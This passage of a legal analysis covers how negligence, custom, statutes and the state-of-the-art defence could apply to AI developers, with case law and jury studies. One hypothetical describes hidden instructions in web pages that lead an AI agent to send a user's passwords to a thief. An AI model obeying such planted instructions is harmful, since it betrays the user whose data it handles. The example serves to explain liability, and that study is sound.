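### Gross disproportion

Hand's formula requires a measure that costs even slightly less than it saves, but not one that costs slightly more. English workplace safety law favours the measure, and can require it even when it costs somewhat more than it saves.

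The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which arose from a miner's death. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911 a mine owner had to make the roof and sides of every underground road secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note from a legal charity, an owner who had failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the failure. Lord Justice Asquith explained what that involved. The owner must place the risk on one scale and the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, on the other. Cost excuses the owner only if the sacrifice is so far out of proportion that the risk looks "insignificant" beside it. In a passage that UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020) quotes for the benefit of pipeline operators, the court added that cost carries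 less weight as the risk grows. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".)

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has had to turn this into something its inspectors can use. HSE has no formula for when a disproportion becomes gross, and notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on the factors that matter. Its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb that it put to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For risks to workers, a company may have to spend up to three times what the measure saves. For risks to the public the multiplier is two if the risk is low and ten if it is high. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), which summarises HSE's view, expresses the test as a ratio. The company may leave out the measure if

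cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

Ramakrishnan's developer has to adopt the comprehensive regime under either test, since the last $150 million of spending removes $800 million of expected harm. If the developer had to take precautions costing up to ten times the expected harm they remove, it would have to take this last step even if it cost nearly $8 billion.

The tests can give different answers for the fourth regime, whose final step costs $800 million and prevents $200 million in expected harm. Because the cost is four times the benefit, the developer may skip the step under Hand's formula or a disproportion factor of two or three, but not under a factor of ten. Which factor applies depends on whether a one in a thousand chance of a $200 billion catastrophe counts as a high risk. HSE tells companies to consider both the risk to each individual and the severity of a major accident.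 These considerations conflict here, because the danger to any one person may be tiny while the accident would be enormous.

HSE also does not let a company use a cost-benefit analysis as its only argument for leaving out a measure, or as an excuse for not following established good practice. A company that relies on such an analysis should vary the uncertain figures to see whether the answer changes. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* requires companies to deduct their own savings from a measure's cost before comparing that cost with the benefit. If the fourth regime also saved the developer $450 million in repairs after launch, its net cost would be $350 million and the ratio would fall to 1.75. The developer would then have to adopt it even with a factor of two.

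The tilt makes sense when the company supplies the estimates and has a motive to skew them. It means spending some money that would have saved more lives elsewhere, but it still limits what the company must spend. Viscusi repeats an example from Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court, in which a regulation costing $100 billion would save ten lives a year for forty years. The cost per life saved is $250 million, about eighteen times today's official US value of a life, so even a test that weighted safety by a factor of ten would not require the regulation.

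Gross disproportion is a test for statutory duties, and someone suing an AI developer for ordinary negligence in England could not rely on it directly. Since 2013, even injured employees have mostly had to prove negligence rather than a breach of health and safety regulations, so the test now matters mainly when the Health and Safety Executive takes action.

### The Pinto memo

In the United States, a jury may be hostile to a company for weighing the cost of a safety measure against the harm it prevents, even if the company did so correctly. The most famous example began in 1972, when a car hit the back of a Ford Pinto that had stopped on a freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and seriously injuring her passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw. The plaintiffs' lawyers blamed the design of the fuel filler pipe and the position of the fuel tank, behind the rear axle. The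 jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are added to compensation. A judge later cut them to $3.5 million.

Ford analysed a design change that would reduce fuel fires after rollovers, because it expected a federal safety rule on the subject. It put the cost at $137.5 million, or $11 a vehicle, and the benefit at $49.6 million. The analysis did not deal with rear-end collisions, yet in the popular version of the story, Ford used it to work out that letting Pinto drivers burn was cheaper than fixing the tank. Viscusi writes that it also served in court as evidence of Ford's callousness.

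Ford's analysis was still poor, because it valued each death at $200,000, a figure based on what courts typically awarded to the estates of people killed in accidents. The benefits needed to be only 2.8 times as large to exceed the costs, and a proper value for the lives would probably have raised them that much.

A memo written for General Motors in 1973 shows how much the result can depend on the value placed on a life. Edward Ivey, the engineer who wrote it, also valued a death at $200,000, and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. Years later a drunk driver hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and the six people inside suffered severe burns. They argued that GM could have removed the danger by moving the fuel tank, at a cost of $8.59 a car, which was nearly four times Ivey's figure. Viscusi redoes the calculation with 55 deaths spread over five million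 cars and a value of $7 million for each life, and gets a benefit of $77 a car, so GM should have moved the tank.

In 1999 the jury awarded the six passengers $4.8 billion in punitive damages. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one juror told Reuters. Another complained that nobody had shown the car was as safe as GM could have made it, a standard no car would meet. Jurors in an earlier case about the fuel tanks on GM's pickup trucks kept telling an interviewer that the company "knew".

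Hindsight makes this worse, because a company choosing a design faces a small chance of death spread over a whole fleet, while the jury sees one dead person and an $11 part. In a 1990 case about an escalator that threw a passenger when somebody pressed the stop button, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the injured passenger comes to court as "a person, not a probability", while the court does not see the people who would be hurt if stop buttons were harder to find. In a suit over an overdose, the jury would likewise not see the ten million people with ordinary questions about medicine.

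### How mock jurors treat a company's sums

Viscusi ran an experiment, published in 2000, to find out whether jurors punish companies for any cost-benefit analysis or only for bad ones. Each of the 489 participants, all eligible for jury service, read one version of a story about a car with a dangerous electrical system. A safer design would have cost the company $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten expected deaths. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since changed the design. The participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then said whether they would award any and how much. A follow-up with 206 people tested two more versions.

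| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the compensation figure | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the US road safety regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Sequel: an engineer's analysis that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
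| Sequel: analysis, with an account of the safety improvements that similar studies had produced | 76% | $1 million |

The safer design cost $4 million for each life saved. The regulator then valued a life at $3 million, so Hand's formula did not require the design, and a company that followed the regulator's own method was right to leave it out. The participants fined that company ten times as much as the one that had done no analysis. Viscusi suspects that the $3 million figure acted as an anchor, and that participants felt the fine had to exceed it to make the company take more care.

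Another result may be a bigger problem for the Hand formula. Viscusi told a further group that the safer design would have cost only $1 million for each life saved, making it well worth having. In that group, 92% favoured punitive damages, and the median award was again $1 million. Responses hardly differed according to whether the precaution was worth its cost, which is the whole issue under Hand's approach.

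These results may not hold in real trials. The participants read a short text alone, without hearing lawyers or experts or having to persuade eleven other jurors. The story began after compensation had been awarded, so they were deciding on punishment, not breach. The versions also differed in how much the company knew about the danger. The company that did no analysis thought there might be some risk, but not a significant one, whereas the others had estimated how many people would die. Some of the extra punishment may have been for knowingly going ahead despite the danger, which the law does treat as worse. In a published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun thought the findings should surprise nobody after the uproar over the Pinto.

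Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that people misapplied negligence rules most badly when the probability was low and the loss large. Ramakrishnan's developer would be in that position. State judges were less prone to mistaken beliefs about risk and less inclined to demand zero risk, which suggests that the problem is smaller in England, where a judge decides negligence cases without a jury. Better instructions may not help American jurors much, since mock jurors in a later experiment by Viscusi (2002) were unwilling or unable to follow model instructions.

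A developer that writes down a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, and then decides against spending more, has created a document that would greatly help a claimant's lawyer. It might conclude that it should write nothing down. Viscusi thinks GM drew that conclusion. By the time of the ignition switch scandal, its staff had been told to avoid words such as "defect", and the company's internal investigation mentioned no safety studies. He admits that nobody has proved that lawsuits caused this. His own results also suggest that avoiding analysis is a poor defence, since 85% of participants wanted to punish the company that had done none. The company fared noticeably better only when it could point to safety improvements that its analyses had produced.

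Viscusi proposes a safe harbour for companies that follow the government's method and use the Department of Transportation's value of a life. If the analysis showed that a measure was not worth its cost, the company could use the analysis as evidence and the claimant could not. A company that found a measure worthwhile and still left it out would get no protection. The idea suits cars better than AI because car makers and regulators can check estimates against decades of crash statistics. An AI developer would supply most of its own probabilities, and a safe harbour would reward it for choosing low ones.

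### The objection to pricing lives

The juror who disliked being treated as a number had a serious point. A company that exposes strangers to a risk of death for its own profit seems to wrong them, and it is odd to say that a large enough profit removes the wrong. Ivey himself wrote in his memo that a human fatality is "really beyond value".

Viscusi replies in *Corporate risk analysis* that everyone trades safety against money. People drive, fly and eat risky food, and few buy the heaviest car on the market for protection. A developer that stops at the comprehensive regime has limited what it will pay for safety, whether or not it writes the limit down. Writing it down lets a court see whether the limit was too low, as it was in both the Ford and GM memos.

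But drivers choose their own cars, while the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack hasn't chosen the risk. People treat a risk imposed on them differently from one they pay to reduce. Viscusi describes a study in which shoppers would pay $1.04 extra for a bottle of insecticide that reduced the chance of injury by 5 in 10,000. When the researchers offered a bottle that increased the chance by only 1 in 10,000, 77% refused to buy it at any discount. Viscusi accepts that an average value undercompensates people who are especially averse to risks they did not choose, and cites estimates of $20 million or more for some workers. He would still normally use the average, because he is not sure whether the stronger reaction reflects a real loss or an exaggerated fear.

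Raising the price does not fully answer the objection to setting one. The objection is strongest when the safeguard would cost only the developer's money. In that case, the English approach seems fairer than Hand's, because it makes the company spend well beyond the break-even point before it can plead cost. The objection is much weaker when the safeguard would hurt other people. Someone who needs a correct dose at two in the morning also has a claim to safety, and a court that refused to weigh one person's risk against another's would have no way to choose between the broad filter and the narrow one.

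## Comparing a company with common practice and published rules

Courts seldom get reliable figures for the Hand formula, so they also look at custom, which is what companies in the same trade usually do about the same danger. If most of them take a precaution, it can't be ruinously expensive, and a company that left it out will struggle to explain why. If none of them take it, the company can say that it was as careful as everyone else. Most American courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care but don't let it decide the case.

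### The tugs without radios

The leading case is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a Second Circuit decision that Judge Hand wrote fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. Around midnight, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. By noon a gale was blowing, and the last barge behind each tug later sank off New Jersey. Other tugs on the route had received a radio forecast and taken shelter, but neither the *Hooper* nor the *Montrose* had a working radio.

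The tugs' owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts have the last word on what care the law requires. A radio was cheap and would have warned both crews in time, so he held the tugs' owner partly liable. (The barges were also to blame, because their pumps had failed.)

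Hand also had a narrower reason, which may matter more for AI. Some tugs carried radios and others did not, so the trade had no settled custom. He said that where some firms had thought the device necessary, a court could at least conclude that "they were right, and the others too slack".

Hurwitz and Lu (2026) write in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that custom deserves weight mainly because it reflects what a trade has learned over time. Tug crews had long experience of storms but little of radios, so their habits were a poor guide to whether a tug needed a radio. AI companies have little experience of any kind, and Hurwitz and Lu think courts may rightly give their customs even less weight than usual.

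### Why doctors get more deference

In most of the United States, doctors who follow the ordinary practice of their profession are not negligent, even if a jury thinks the profession should do more. The best-known exception is the Washington Supreme Court's *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling's eye doctors had seen her for years about her contact lenses before they first measured her eye pressure in 1968, when she was 32. By then, glaucoma had destroyed most of her field of vision. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under forty, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court still held the doctors negligent, without leaving the question to a jury, because the test was cheap and harmless and could have prevented permanent damage.

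The court did not calculate the costs and benefits of testing. As a hypothetical example, suppose each test costs $10. Testing 25,000 young patients then costs $250,000 and finds one case, which seems a fair price for saving someone's sight. But if 3% of healthy patients get a worrying result and need another $200 of tests, the total is about $400,000, and it grows each time doctors repeat the screening. The profession's custom may have reflected costs like these, and a court that overrides a custom can easily miss them.

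One of the judges, Robert Utter, agreed with the result but found it illogical to call the doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He thought the court was imposing something close to strict liability. The ruling provoked a backlash, and Washington's legislature passed a statute the next year to restore the old rule, according to *Helling v. Carey*, a guide by the law firm Brandon J. Broderick. The guide adds that no other state has formally adopted the decision. But the statute did not restore the old rule. Utter himself wrote the Washington Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Harris v. Groth*, which held that the legislature's words "reasonably prudent" had confirmed *Helling*, as LexPlug's *Harris v. Groth* explains.

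English courts also defer to doctors. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not liable if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the treatment, but *Bolitho* (1997) allows a judge to reject an opinion that does not withstand logical analysis.

### What the leading AI companies do

Only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a document that describes which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards it will add if a model has them. All three test whether their models can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and they publish test results in a system card or model card when they release a major model. In its findings for *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature called these frameworks an industry best practice, but added that some developers' reporting was neither consistent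 nor sufficient. A leading developer without a framework would now find it hard to defend itself by pointing to its competitors.

The companies differ more in how they respond to finding a dangerous ability in a model. For instance, OpenAI has used identity checks, while Anthropic has passed some queries to a weaker model. OpenAI, Google and Meta have published the weights of some of their models, and Anthropic has kept all of Claude's private.

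Hand's narrower reason fits a trade like this well. A claimant can point to a safeguard that one company already uses and argue that its rivals were slack to leave it out. If OpenAI can check identities and stay in business, a competitor can't easily say that such checks are unaffordable. But the competitor has a better answer than the tug owner had. A radio does the same job on every tug, whereas a less capable model may not need the safeguard, or another measure may already provide the same protection.

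The companies may also all lag together, because they watch one another. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up an earlier promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, partly because its competitors had not promised the same. A custom that forms this way shows what precautions companies think they can take while racing each other, so a court has good reason to give it little weight.

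### When a company breaks its own policy

American courts generally let a jury hear that a defendant broke its own safety rules. The breach is evidence of carelessness but not proof. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a Massachusetts prosecution brought after a truck without a reversing alarm backed into a police officer and killed him. The company's own safety manual required the alarm, although no statute did.

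A written policy helps a claimant because it shows that the company knew of the danger, had thought of the measure and considered it affordable. It doesn't show that the law required the measure, since companies can choose to be more careful than they have to be. A policy also doesn't usually create a legal duty by itself. A claimant who argues that a company's promise created a duty typically has to show that someone relied on the promise or that it increased the danger.

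California uses this kind of evidence in its suit over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued experiments despite signs that its safeguards could not contain its models. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, so the alleged breaches matter partly because they would make OpenAI's assurances to the public misleading. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the competition law, as well as court orders and any profits from the violations.

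Judging a company by its own policy could punish it for writing a good one. Suppose one developer's policy requires two people to read every conversation its software flags for suicide risk, while its rival's policy requires one. At each company, only one person reads a flagged conversation and misjudges it, and the user dies. Both companies took the same care, but only the first broke its policy, so its lawyers would probably advise it to weaken the requirement.

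American evidence law deals with a similar problem. A claimant generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was careless before it, because companies might then put off improvements. Xinhua reports that OpenAI has been tightening internet access in its test environments since the attack. That change alone would not prove the earlier arrangements negligent. Policies get no such general protection, but a judge can tell the jury that a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does. In the example above, the first developer's best defence would be that one reader was enough.

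### What the new AI laws say about care

In 2024 California nearly enacted a version of negligence for AI developers. The bill, SB 1047, referred to a duty "to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm (quoted in Choi, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, 2024). It would also have required safety testing and a "kill switch" (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which left the ordinary duty of care in place.

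SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure instead. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Developers must not make materially false statements about these risks, and breaking the law can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50.

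SB 53 comes closest to SB 1047 in an opening finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is close to Hand's idea that care should increase with the likely harm, but a finding only explains why lawmakers acted. A claimant can quote it to a judge but can't sue anyone for breaching it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The act also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. Legislators first passed a version that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban.

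In the EU, the main written benchmark for these companies is the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories to that chapter commit to a state-of-the-art safety framework. The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice, whereas in a product liability defence the phrase concerns what a manufacturer could have known or done. The Code's standard is more demanding than American negligence law as the law professor Choi describes it, because he would not expect a reasonable AI engineer to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice.

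Following the Code helps a company show the Commission that it complies with the EU's AI Act, but it does not settle whether the company was negligent. The same will be true of the official European standards meant to follow. Hurwitz and Lu note that a company that meets those standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, but that the effect on a claim for compensation will depend on each country's law.

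Congress could override the state laws. In June 2026 two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft bill, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. SB 53 would probably fall under such a ban. An ordinary negligence claim might survive, because negligence law applies to everyone and doesn't target AI. A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but it would give AI companies a federal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

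### When breaking a rule proves negligence

If a statute tells people exactly what to do, many American courts treat an unexcused violation as negligence without asking whether the conduct was reasonable. Lawyers call this negligence per se. It applies only if the statute aims to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court applied the rule to a man who drove a buggy at night without lights. The court refused to apply it in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), where the defendant had injured a patient while practising medicine without a licence, because the missing licence did not show that he had treated her carelessly. Courts also excuse some violations, for example when obeying the statute would have been more dangerous than breaking it.

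SB 53 would be of little use to the parents of a teenager who killed himself after talking to a chatbot, because the framework it requires is about catastrophes. It could be much more useful to the victims of a catastrophe. A large developer has to comply with its own framework, so breaking a promise in it also violates the statute. The victims could then argue negligence per se, although a court might treat the violation only as evidence of negligence, since the law leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

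This makes the worry about good policies more serious. A large developer can't avoid the problem by having no framework, but SB 53 lets it decide how much to promise. A promise to "consider appropriate mitigations" is almost impossible to break. If the company materially changes its framework, it must publish a justification within 30 days, which should at least make removing a specific promise embarrassing.

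The EU's new product liability directive has a similar rule. A court presumes a product defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. English law has no doctrine of negligence per se.

### Why following the rules is rarely a defence

Someone who follows a safety rule can still be negligent, as a driver can be while staying under the speed limit in thick fog. Safety rules usually set a minimum, and their writers may not have considered the particular danger. Hurwitz and Lu looked at 107 American cases that discussed industry standards and found that compliance was almost never conclusive. They warn that the sample is not comprehensive, and they used ChatGPT to look for patterns in it and draft the discussion, so their survey can't be used to estimate how often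 defendants win. The general rule is much older than the survey and does not depend on it.

In a federal suit in Florida over a fatal crash, the judge let Tesla use an industry standard that classifies its driver-assistance system as needing constant human supervision. The jury still ordered the company to pay more than $240 million.

Complying with AI standards may be an especially weak defence because many describe a process. The *AI Risk Management Framework* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tells companies to identify and manage risks, but leaves measurements and thresholds to human judgment. The developer of a companion app could follow it carefully and still have no plan for responding to a teenager who talks about suicide.

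Compliance has some value because it gives an expert witness something firmer than personal opinion to rely on. It also often defeats a claim for punitive damages, which matters a great deal given how jurors treat corporate defendants. Legislatures can give compliance more legal weight. In Texas, a car maker that meets the federal safety standards is presumed not liable, though a claimant can rebut this presumption by showing that the standards were inadequate.

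Federal rules can also block a claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety systems. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), federal approval of a drug's label did not prevent a patient from suing over its warnings. Unless Congress clearly says otherwise, courts will probably treat a claim against an AI company more like *Wyeth* than *Geier*.

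Fathom, an AI policy organisation, thinks this leaves too much to juries. A jury may have to decide whether a company chose sensible tests ten years earlier, and by then companies will learn little from the verdict about what to do next. Fathom wants experts to keep the standards up to date and to give companies a clear way to meet them. That would help with routine precautions, but courts would still need a way to handle an expert standard that was out of date.

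### Treating AI engineers as professionals

Courts could also judge AI engineers the way they judge doctors. Choi raised the question in *AI Malpractice* and makes a case for it in his 2024 essay. Where experts disagree about the best method, malpractice law accepts any established school of practice, including a minority one. An engineer would be liable for departing from every accepted practice, or for doing something so plainly bad that nobody needs an expert to say so. Choi thinks this might suit a field whose methods are still changing, and it would make insiders testify in public about what their companies normally do.

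His own description of the industry weakens the case for giving up the ordinary standard, at least if AI developers agree on what practice is reasonable. He writes that they form a fairly small community and use similar methods, which makes such agreement more likely. And if only a few competing companies set the custom, deferring to it comes close to letting defendants write their own rules, which Hand refused to let the tug owners do.

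Unlike most software engineers, doctors also answer to licensing boards that can stop them from practising. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes making AI engineering a licensed profession too, with required training and liability for malpractice. This is more attractive than deferring to the industry as it is now, but courts can't create a profession by themselves.

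### Counting injuries

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, would compare results instead of practices. Under his test, an algorithm is negligent if it causes injury more often than everyone who does the same task, counting humans and AI systems together. Suppose that two self-driving systems share the roads with human drivers:

| | First year: miles | First year: crashes | Later year: miles | Later year: crashes |
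|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 900 million | 1,800 | 350 million | 700 |
| System A | 80 million | 80 | 600 million | 600 |
| System B | 20 million | 30 | 50 million | 75 |
| Everyone | 1 billion | 1,910 | 1 billion | 1,375 |

In the first year, the combined rate is 1.91 crashes per million miles, so system B passes with a rate of 1.5. In the later year, B's rate is still 1.5, but it fails because system A now does most of the driving and has lowered the combined rate to about 1.38. The standard rises as the technology improves, without anyone having to decide what a reasonable algorithm would do.

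But the test doesn't account for the cost of doing better. System A passes in both years even if its maker could halve its crashes with a $1 million software fix. If each crash costs $20,000, the fix would save $6 million in the later year, so the maker would be negligent under Hand's formula for leaving it out.

The test works worst for rare harms. Suppose that computer security work, by people and AI together, leads to one disaster in every 100 million hours, and that a new model has done 10 million hours. A model twice as dangerous as average would have about an 82% chance of causing no disaster in that time, and so of passing. An average model would have a nearly 10% chance of having caused a disaster, and its recorded rate would then be ten times the benchmark. With so few events, the result depends mostly on luck, and a dangerous model may pass every year until it causes a disaster.

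## The defence that the danger could not have been known

Copying competitors is a weak defence, and it failed for the tugs' owner in *The T. J. Hooper*. A company has a stronger defence if it can show that nobody, inside or outside the trade, could have known about the danger or removed it. Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defence, but they use "state of the art" to mean what the trade usually does, what engineers could have built, or what scientists could have known. A defence that succeeds under one of these meanings can fail under the others.

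### One phrase with three meanings

Suppose an AI agent reads web pages for its user, and some pages contain hidden instructions to send the user's passwords to a thief. A researcher discovers this trick and publishes it in January. In June an engineer builds a filter that stops most of these attacks and leaves the agent useful. By December most developers have installed one. If an agent without a filter then leaks a password, the developer's legal position depends on when it sold the agent.

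| When the developer sold the agent | Could anyone have known of the danger? | Could the developer have installed a filter? | Did most developers use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous November | No | No | No |
| March | Yes | No | No |
| August | Yes | Yes | No |
| The following January | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer that sold its agent in August can defend itself only by appealing to custom. One that sold in March has a good defence against the claim that it should have installed a filter, because no filter existed. But it could have known about the trick, so it could have warned users or kept the agent away from their passwords. Only the developer that sold in November can say that nobody had reason to take any precaution.

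### What engineers could have built

When an American court compares a design with a safer one, the safer design usually has to have been feasible at the time of manufacture. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which Ausness calls a "flying deathtrap" in *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!*, had no seat belts, brakes or landing gear, but a court would learn nothing useful by comparing it with a modern airliner.

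The Texas Supreme Court explained how to judge feasibility in a case about a fishing boat. In May 1973 Samuel Bailey's boat hit a half-submerged tree stump and threw him into the water. The propeller killed him, either at once or when the boat, with its motor still running, circled back. His family sued the seller, arguing that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the motor when the driver falls out and pulls a cord attached to his body.

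Racing boats had used homemade kill switches for thirty years. The inventor George Horton had begun work on a simple commercial version in November 1972, and he testified that it needed no technical breakthrough. But the seller had assembled and sold Bailey's boat in March 1973, and Horton kept his idea to himself until he got a patent the following year. The seller's witnesses said nobody could have bought a kill switch before then. The jury found the boat was not defective.

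In *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* (1980), the Texas Supreme Court restored a verdict after an appeal court had ordered a new trial. The appeal court thought that the lack of kill switches on the market showed only how careful the seller had been, which is irrelevant under strict liability. Justice McGee's opinion distinguished custom, which is evidence of how carefully a company behaved, from the state of the art, which is evidence of whether a safer product was possible and so matters even under strict liability. He defined the state of the art as the technology of the time, including scientific knowledge, cost and the practical difficulty of putting an idea to use.

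McGee also treated feasibility as a matter of degree. The claimant's best evidence is that somebody already used the safer design, and the defendant's best evidence is that nobody could have made it. Between these extremes, a defendant can show that an invention was too new to install, too expensive, or likely to make the product less useful. None of this is a complete defence, and the jury weighs it with everything else, including the size of the risk.

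A safeguard that exists only in a research paper is a little like Horton's kill switch in March 1973, a sound idea that nobody could yet buy. But a leading AI developer would have trouble arguing that such a safeguard was unavailable, because it employs people who can turn a published method into working software. Boatland was a dealer that could hardly have been expected to invent a kill switch, and it couldn't have copied Horton's because he was keeping it secret.

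### Asbestos and the refusal to hear the defence

A company may also argue that the danger could not have been discovered with the science of the time. The most hostile response to this defence came from the New Jersey Supreme Court in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). Workers exposed to asbestos, and the families of some who had died, sued its manufacturers and distributors for failing to warn them. The companies replied that the danger was undiscovered, and scientifically undiscoverable, when they sold the asbestos. The only question before the court was whether they could raise that defence, and it held that they could not.

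The Environmental Law Reporter's digest of *Beshada* (1983) explains that the court considered blame irrelevant to strict liability. A court therefore assumes the manufacturer knew of the danger, whatever scientists knew at the time, and asks only whether a warning would have made the product safer without making it less useful. The court thought this would help spread the cost of injuries and spare juries a confusing argument about what scientists could have discovered decades earlier.

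The court also reasoned that what scientists know about a product depends partly on how much the industry spends on research. Of the court's reasons, this is probably the best one for applying *Beshada* to AI, because leading developers control access to their most capable models and do much of the research on them. If ignorance is a defence, a developer can benefit from doing little research.

The obvious objection is that no company can warn about a danger that nobody can discover. It could only warn that its product might be harmful in some unknown way, which would not have helped an asbestos worker decide to wear a mask.

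### The girl with grey teeth

The same court retreated two years later. Carol Ann Feldman was born in February 1960. From that autumn until the end of 1963, her father, a doctor, gave her an antibiotic called Declomycin whenever a childhood illness might lead to a second infection. It turned her teeth grey. She sued the manufacturer, Lederle, for failing to warn doctors, and Lederle said it hadn't known of the side effect.

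In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a manufacturer has to warn only of dangers that it knew or should have known about. "A warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing," Justice Schreiber wrote. The court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances without overruling it. In practice that meant asbestos, since the court's order in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1984) applied *Beshada* to every asbestos case then pending. Asbestos companies argued that this denied them the equal protection of the law, but a federal court rejected the argument in a separate case with the same name, *In Re Asbestos Litigation* (1986). *Beshada* survives in that narrow form, and a 2020 decision published by New Jersey Courts still restates its rule.

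Lederle lost anyway. The evidence about what it could have known in 1960 was mixed. A 1956 article had reported that drugs of this family built up in the growing teeth and bones of mice, and in 1959 a doctor noted dark staining in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses. Lederle's expert answered that these patients were unusual and that only controlled studies could have proved a link to Declomycin. But in November 1962 Lederle proposed to the US drug regulator a warning that such drugs might discolour children's teeth, and it kept selling Declomycin without the warning until December 1963. Even if the danger was unknowable when Carol Ann took her first dose, Lederle knew about it well before her last, and the court ordered a new trial.

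The trial judge was wrong to ask only what Lederle knew in 1960. A developer that keeps a model on sale for two years should likewise expect a court to ask what it knew in each month that the claimant used the model.

Schreiber also made the defence harder to prove by requiring the manufacturer to show that the information was not reasonably available, since the manufacturer knows the field and often does its own testing. A court holds the manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert who keeps up with research, and the manufacturer cannot wait for a definitive study. Complaints from a substantial number of doctors or patients would have been enough to require a warning. A chatbot company receives such complaints every day, along with the conversations that caused them, so it would struggle to argue that a pattern in those conversations was unknowable.

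### California's compromise

Carl Anderson worked as an electrician in a California naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976, near men fitting and removing asbestos insulation, and he developed lung disease. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court declined to follow *Beshada*, which also concerned asbestos. Justice Panelli's opinion allows a manufacturer to show that a risk was neither known nor knowable from the best scientific knowledge available when it sold the product. Without that limit, he wrote, the manufacturer would in effect insure everyone who used the product. And if a warning always protected the manufacturer, companies would print warnings too broad to be useful.

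Panelli insisted that this was still different from negligence. Suppose that a developer's own tests show that its model is safe with teenagers, but outside researchers have published good evidence that it isn't. In a negligence case, a jury might find that the developer was reasonable to trust its own tests. Under strict liability, if the scientific community knew of the danger, the developer had to warn users about it, whatever its own tests showed. Justice Mosk, who wrote separately, thought the difference was often very small in practice, because a claimant loses under either theory if the danger was unknowable.

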